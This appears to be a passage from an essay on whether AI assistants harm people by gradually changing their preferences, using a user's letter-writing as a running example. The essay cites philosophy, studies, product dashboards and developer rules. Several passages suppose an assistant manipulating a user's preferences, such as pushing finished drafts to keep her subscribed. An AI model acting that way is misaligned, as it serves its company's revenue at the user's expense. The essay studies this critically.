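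In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman responded to cases like these by asking how the desire came about. He held, roughly, that a desire is a person's own if she wouldn't have resisted its development had she paid attention to it, and if nothing was impairing her ability to reflect. Alice's new attitude would fail this test if she objected on learning that the assistant calmed her because calm users are easier to satisfy. If she didn't object, we would still need to know whether months of soothing had weakened her ability to object.

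*Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) uses the term "preference-change preferences" for people's wishes about how their preferences form. Someone may be happy if a friend teaches them to love opera but furious if subliminal messages cause the same change. But disliking the process doesn't always count against the result. A pianist may hate how her mother bullied her into practising and still love the piano.

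### Growing into new values

Christman's test applies to changes that have already happened, whereas the philosopher L. A. Paul wrote about people who have to decide beforehand. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argued that some experiences, such as having a child, teach people something they couldn't learn otherwise and also change what they care about. A woman considering motherhood doesn't know what it will be like for her, and she will judge it by values she doesn't yet have.

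Starting to use an assistant seems less drastic, since Ana can try it for a week and stop. But years of use might add up to a change that wouldn't be noticeable in any single week.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) discusses a proposal by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who thinks people should choose by a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. Suppose Ana values a year of writing letters at 10 and the time she would save by not writing at 6. After a year with the assistant, she would value the letters at 2 and the time still at 6. If her present and future selves count equally, both options average 6 and she has no reason to prefer either. By this method, she should keep writing if her present self counts slightly more, and stop if it counts slightly less.

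An assistant that learns only from a user's past behaviour gives no weight to the user's future self. In the paper's simulations, anchoring AI systems more strongly to past preferences left the population worse off, though updating quickly could offset some of the harm.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes people who deliberately grow into values they don't yet have. A student might take a music appreciation class because she suspects there is more in a symphony than she can hear. She can't fully explain why the class is worth the effort, because understanding its value is part of what she hopes to gain. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) applies this account to life decisions that people make with AI. It argues that aspiring takes practice, disappointment and time, and that current AI systems are poorly suited to such a slow process. It also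 accepts that families, teachers and stories always shape what people aspire to, so outside influence can't be the whole problem.

Aspiration is a good sign that a change is the person's own, but many harmless changes happen without it. For example, people come to love cities they moved to for the cheap rent. People can also aspire to something bad, such as becoming a more devoted member of a cult.

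### Why later approval settles so little

People often decide by predicting how they will feel afterwards. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) describes choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She stays in to work because she expects to be glad tomorrow that she did, which seems sensible. But a fourteen-year-old thinking of having a baby can also correctly predict that she will love the child and be glad she had it. Harman thinks the girl should wait anyway. If she waits, she will probably be glad of that too, and the same reasoning can't justify both choices.

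The young mother's gladness is reasonable, which makes it harder to dismiss than gladness that rests on a mistake, as when a drug leads someone to make terrible choices and feel happy with them. Harman also imagines joining the Army Reserves and coming to value toughness and respect for authority, which she doesn't care about now. She argues that even in this case, knowing she would be glad isn't a good reason to join.

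Ana may be happy whether she lets an assistant write her letters and enjoys the free evenings or keeps writing them herself, so a company that surveyed her would find a satisfied customer in both cases. Looking inward may not help her much either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that a drift away from one's deeper values can feel like an authentic preference.

When a person's goals have changed, her regret is more informative than her approval. We would expect her to approve if the change suited her, but also if it had replaced the standards she would have judged it by. If she regrets the change, some of those standards have probably survived. But people also regret things out of guilt, or because someone has described an ordinary habit in unflattering terms.

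### Evidence that doesn't depend on approval

Ana's wishes from before she had an assistant can't be a product of using it, so they are an independent check. They can still be a bad guide, as with Derek, who longed to be a poet but would have hated being one. Lang (2025) points out in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* that people are allowed to revise their wills, divorce and withdraw consent partly because we accept that their values really change.

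Knowing how an influence works gives people a chance to object to it, but the failure of warnings about biased autocomplete suggests that this knowledge doesn't fully protect them. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that manipulation can succeed even when its target knows about and understands it.

A changed goal does less damage if the person can go back. If Ana can still write a decent letter and her friends still answer, she can start writing to them again. But she will do so only if she wants to, and what she wants may have changed. And permanence alone doesn't make a change harmful, since some good changes, such as becoming a parent, are permanent.

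It also matters who gains from the change. A piano teacher's job is to help her pupil manage without her, but a company that sells subscriptions to an assistant loses money when customers stop needing it. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), people would need full confidence that an assistant had no conflict of interest before following its recommendations about their life goals. A conflict of interest is a reason to look harder at a change, but it doesn't prove harm, since a shop that gives free lessons to sell pianos may also give someone a lifelong love of music.

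These considerations can conflict. Respecting Alice's earlier wishes means refusing to order her fast food, but keeping the decision reversible means letting her change her mind.

### Two Anas

Suppose that after a year with an assistant, Ana really does care less about writing to seven of her friends. She might be glad to be rid of it, or she might wish, when she thinks about it, that she still wanted to write.

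| Test | Ana who is glad | Ana who regrets it |
|---|---|---|
| Elster: did she stop wanting something because it was out of reach? | No, unless her friends have stopped writing real letters | No, unless her friends have stopped writing real letters |
| Frankfurt: does she want the desires she now has? | Yes | No |
| Christman: would she accept how the change came about? | Perhaps not, if the assistant pushed finished drafts to keep her subscribed | Probably not |
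| Paul: could she have judged the change beforehand? | Only in part | Only in part |
| Callard: was she working towards a new value? | Only if she had been trying to spend her evenings differently | No |

The Ana with regrets has lost something by her own standards, though perhaps not much. She can set aside an afternoon to write, and that may revive her wish to do it. She may also find that what she misses is thinking of herself as a friend who writes.

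It is harder to tell whether the Ana who is glad has been harmed. Perhaps her parents had drilled letter-writing into her as a duty, and a year without it loosened their hold. Or perhaps a year of finished drafts wore away something she loved, along with the part of her that would have minded. She would sound the same in both cases. An old diary might tell them apart. It would also help to explain to her exactly why the assistant kept offering drafts, and see whether she objected. If none of this turned up anything she would object to, it is hard to see how the change harmed her. (Her friends may feel that it harmed them.)

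### Serving long-term aspirations

An assistant could try to serve what people say they want in the long run instead of what they want in the moment, which they often regret. Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *AI and Agency* and report two surveys of American AI users. In the first, people mainly valued AI for getting tasks done, finding information and learning, and less often reported social or emotional benefits. In the second, people who felt able to shape the AI's output felt more in control and reported larger gains in what they could do. But they may have felt in control because the AI was already working well for them, and neither survey tested whether anyone's goals had changed.

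*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* provides stronger evidence that long-term wishes are worth serving. It compared recommendations based on what people ideally wanted with recommendations based on their actual preferences. In a preregistered test with 6,488 people, targeting ideals benefited users and had advantages for companies too. The experiment did not test whether people's ideals change with use.

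Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) suggests that platforms find out what users ideally want by asking them directly or relying on signals that take some deliberation. An assistant could also try to infer it. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026) describes a prototype that infers long-term strivings from people's computer use. The prototype advised one of the paper's authors to spend half an hour finishing an evaluation of a family safety service and then send their parents an update. The Ana with regrets might welcome a similar nudge about her friends, if she didn't mind the assistant watching what she did all day.

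Any record of someone's aspirations can go out of date. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. An assistant can "drop anchor" and hold a user to the values she started with, or "chase the horizon" and follow whatever she values now. He proposes that the assistant reason with her instead, and sometimes ask whether she has changed her mind or is just finding her aspirations hard to live up to.

In an experiment in *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), an assistant that paused for consent reduced task completion about as much as one that firmly resisted. The paper recommends saving such checks for high-stakes decisions and letting users depart from their old profile without having to correct it first. For most of Ana's letters, the assistant should probably write the draft without asking first.

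### Showing users their own habits

In July 2026, Anthropic released a test version of a dashboard that summarises up to a year of a user's conversations with Claude. According to Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026), the dashboard shows when people use Claude and what for, and occasionally displays questions such as what they want to keep doing themselves even if Claude could do it faster. Users can also set quiet hours or schedule reminders to take a break.

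That question could prompt people to step back in much the way Frankfurt describes. The usage figures are less helpful, because they would show Ana how many drafts she had asked for but not whether she still cared about writing. The reminders may also have less effect than the phone limits in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, because people can dismiss the reminders, while the limits blocked apps. Anthropic published no results on whether the dashboard changes what people do or what they want.

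The dashboard also suggests ways to use Claude more effectively, such as starting a "Project" to avoid repeating the same background. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic launches Reflect, a Claude dashboard that visualizes your AI usage* (2026) reports TechCrunch's criticism that this is subtle marketing that deepens reliance and discourages switching to rivals. The dashboard could both help people reflect and market Claude to them. To find out which effect is larger, Anthropic could give it to a random half of users and compare the two halves' choices and use of Claude six months later.

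### Rules for assistants

Developers have also published rules about reliance. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model not to foster excessive reliance or engagement that isn't in a person's genuine interest. It accepts reliance the person would endorse on reflection. OpenAI's Model Spec tells the company's models to support users' ties with other people and not to encourage emotional reliance. Anthropic's standard is close to Frankfurt's and has the same weakness, because the Ana who is glad would endorse her reliance even if the assistant had made her glad.

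Researchers can test whether assistants behave as such rules require. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scores how well assistants support human agency. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) uses 250 scenarios in which what a user wants now conflicts with a long-term goal. Both examine only the assistant's replies, so they don't show what happens to the goals of people who read such replies for a year. Researchers have also tested mathematical penalties for shifting users' preferences, but only on simulated users.

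### Interfaces other than chat

Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that the chat window is part of the trouble. A chatbot usually gives one confident answer and hides the choices behind it, whereas a spreadsheet shows its assumptions in its formulas. Ghosh and colleagues suggest sliders, simulations and single-task tools, which leave people to define the problem and judge the result.

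An assistant could give the woman with a job offer far from her ageing father a slider to set how much weight to give time with him. By moving it, she could see that the recommendation reverses depending on that weight, which only she can choose.

Other designs keep the chatbot but slow it down. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists interfaces that delay a suggestion for 30 seconds, hide it until the user asks, or require her to decide first. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) proposes showing several AI personas at once, so that users see disagreement.

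These designs might protect people's judgement, but we can still only guess whether they protect people's goals. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* describes multi-persona designs as under-evaluated. Ghosh and colleagues say researchers still need to evaluate the alternatives to chat, and acknowledge that conversation benefits some people, including language learners and people with certain disabilities.

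### Who decides which goals to protect?

If Ana asks for a draft and the assistant gently asks whether she would rather write it herself, she may reasonably feel that this is none of its business. Protecting people's goals can be paternalistic, in that it interferes with their choices for their own good. Some users may prefer assistants that score lower on *HumanAgencyBench*, and someone who wants to stop caring about letters is entitled to do so.

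One reply, made in *Constructive Alignment* (2026), is that every assistant affects people's preferences, so designers can't avoid responsibility by doing nothing. The paper points out that societies already shape some preferences on purpose, as when public health campaigns discourage smoking. It also cites feminist scholarship on how inequality shapes what people want from work and family life. An assistant that protected a woman's existing goals might therefore protect her belief that her husband's career should come first.

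Neutrality is impossible, but this reply doesn't show that companies have the authority to decide which goals are worth keeping. Governments that discourage smoking have strong evidence that it kills people, and voters can remove them. Nobody has comparable evidence that letting an assistant write your letters is harmful, and users can't vote out the leaders of Anthropic or OpenAI.

The objection is weaker when people choose the protection themselves. Ana could tell her assistant in January not to draft letters to her three closest friends. If she asked for a draft in June, it could remind her of the rule and wait a day before dropping it. The delay would keep her from abandoning the rule just because she was tired one evening, while still letting her change her mind.
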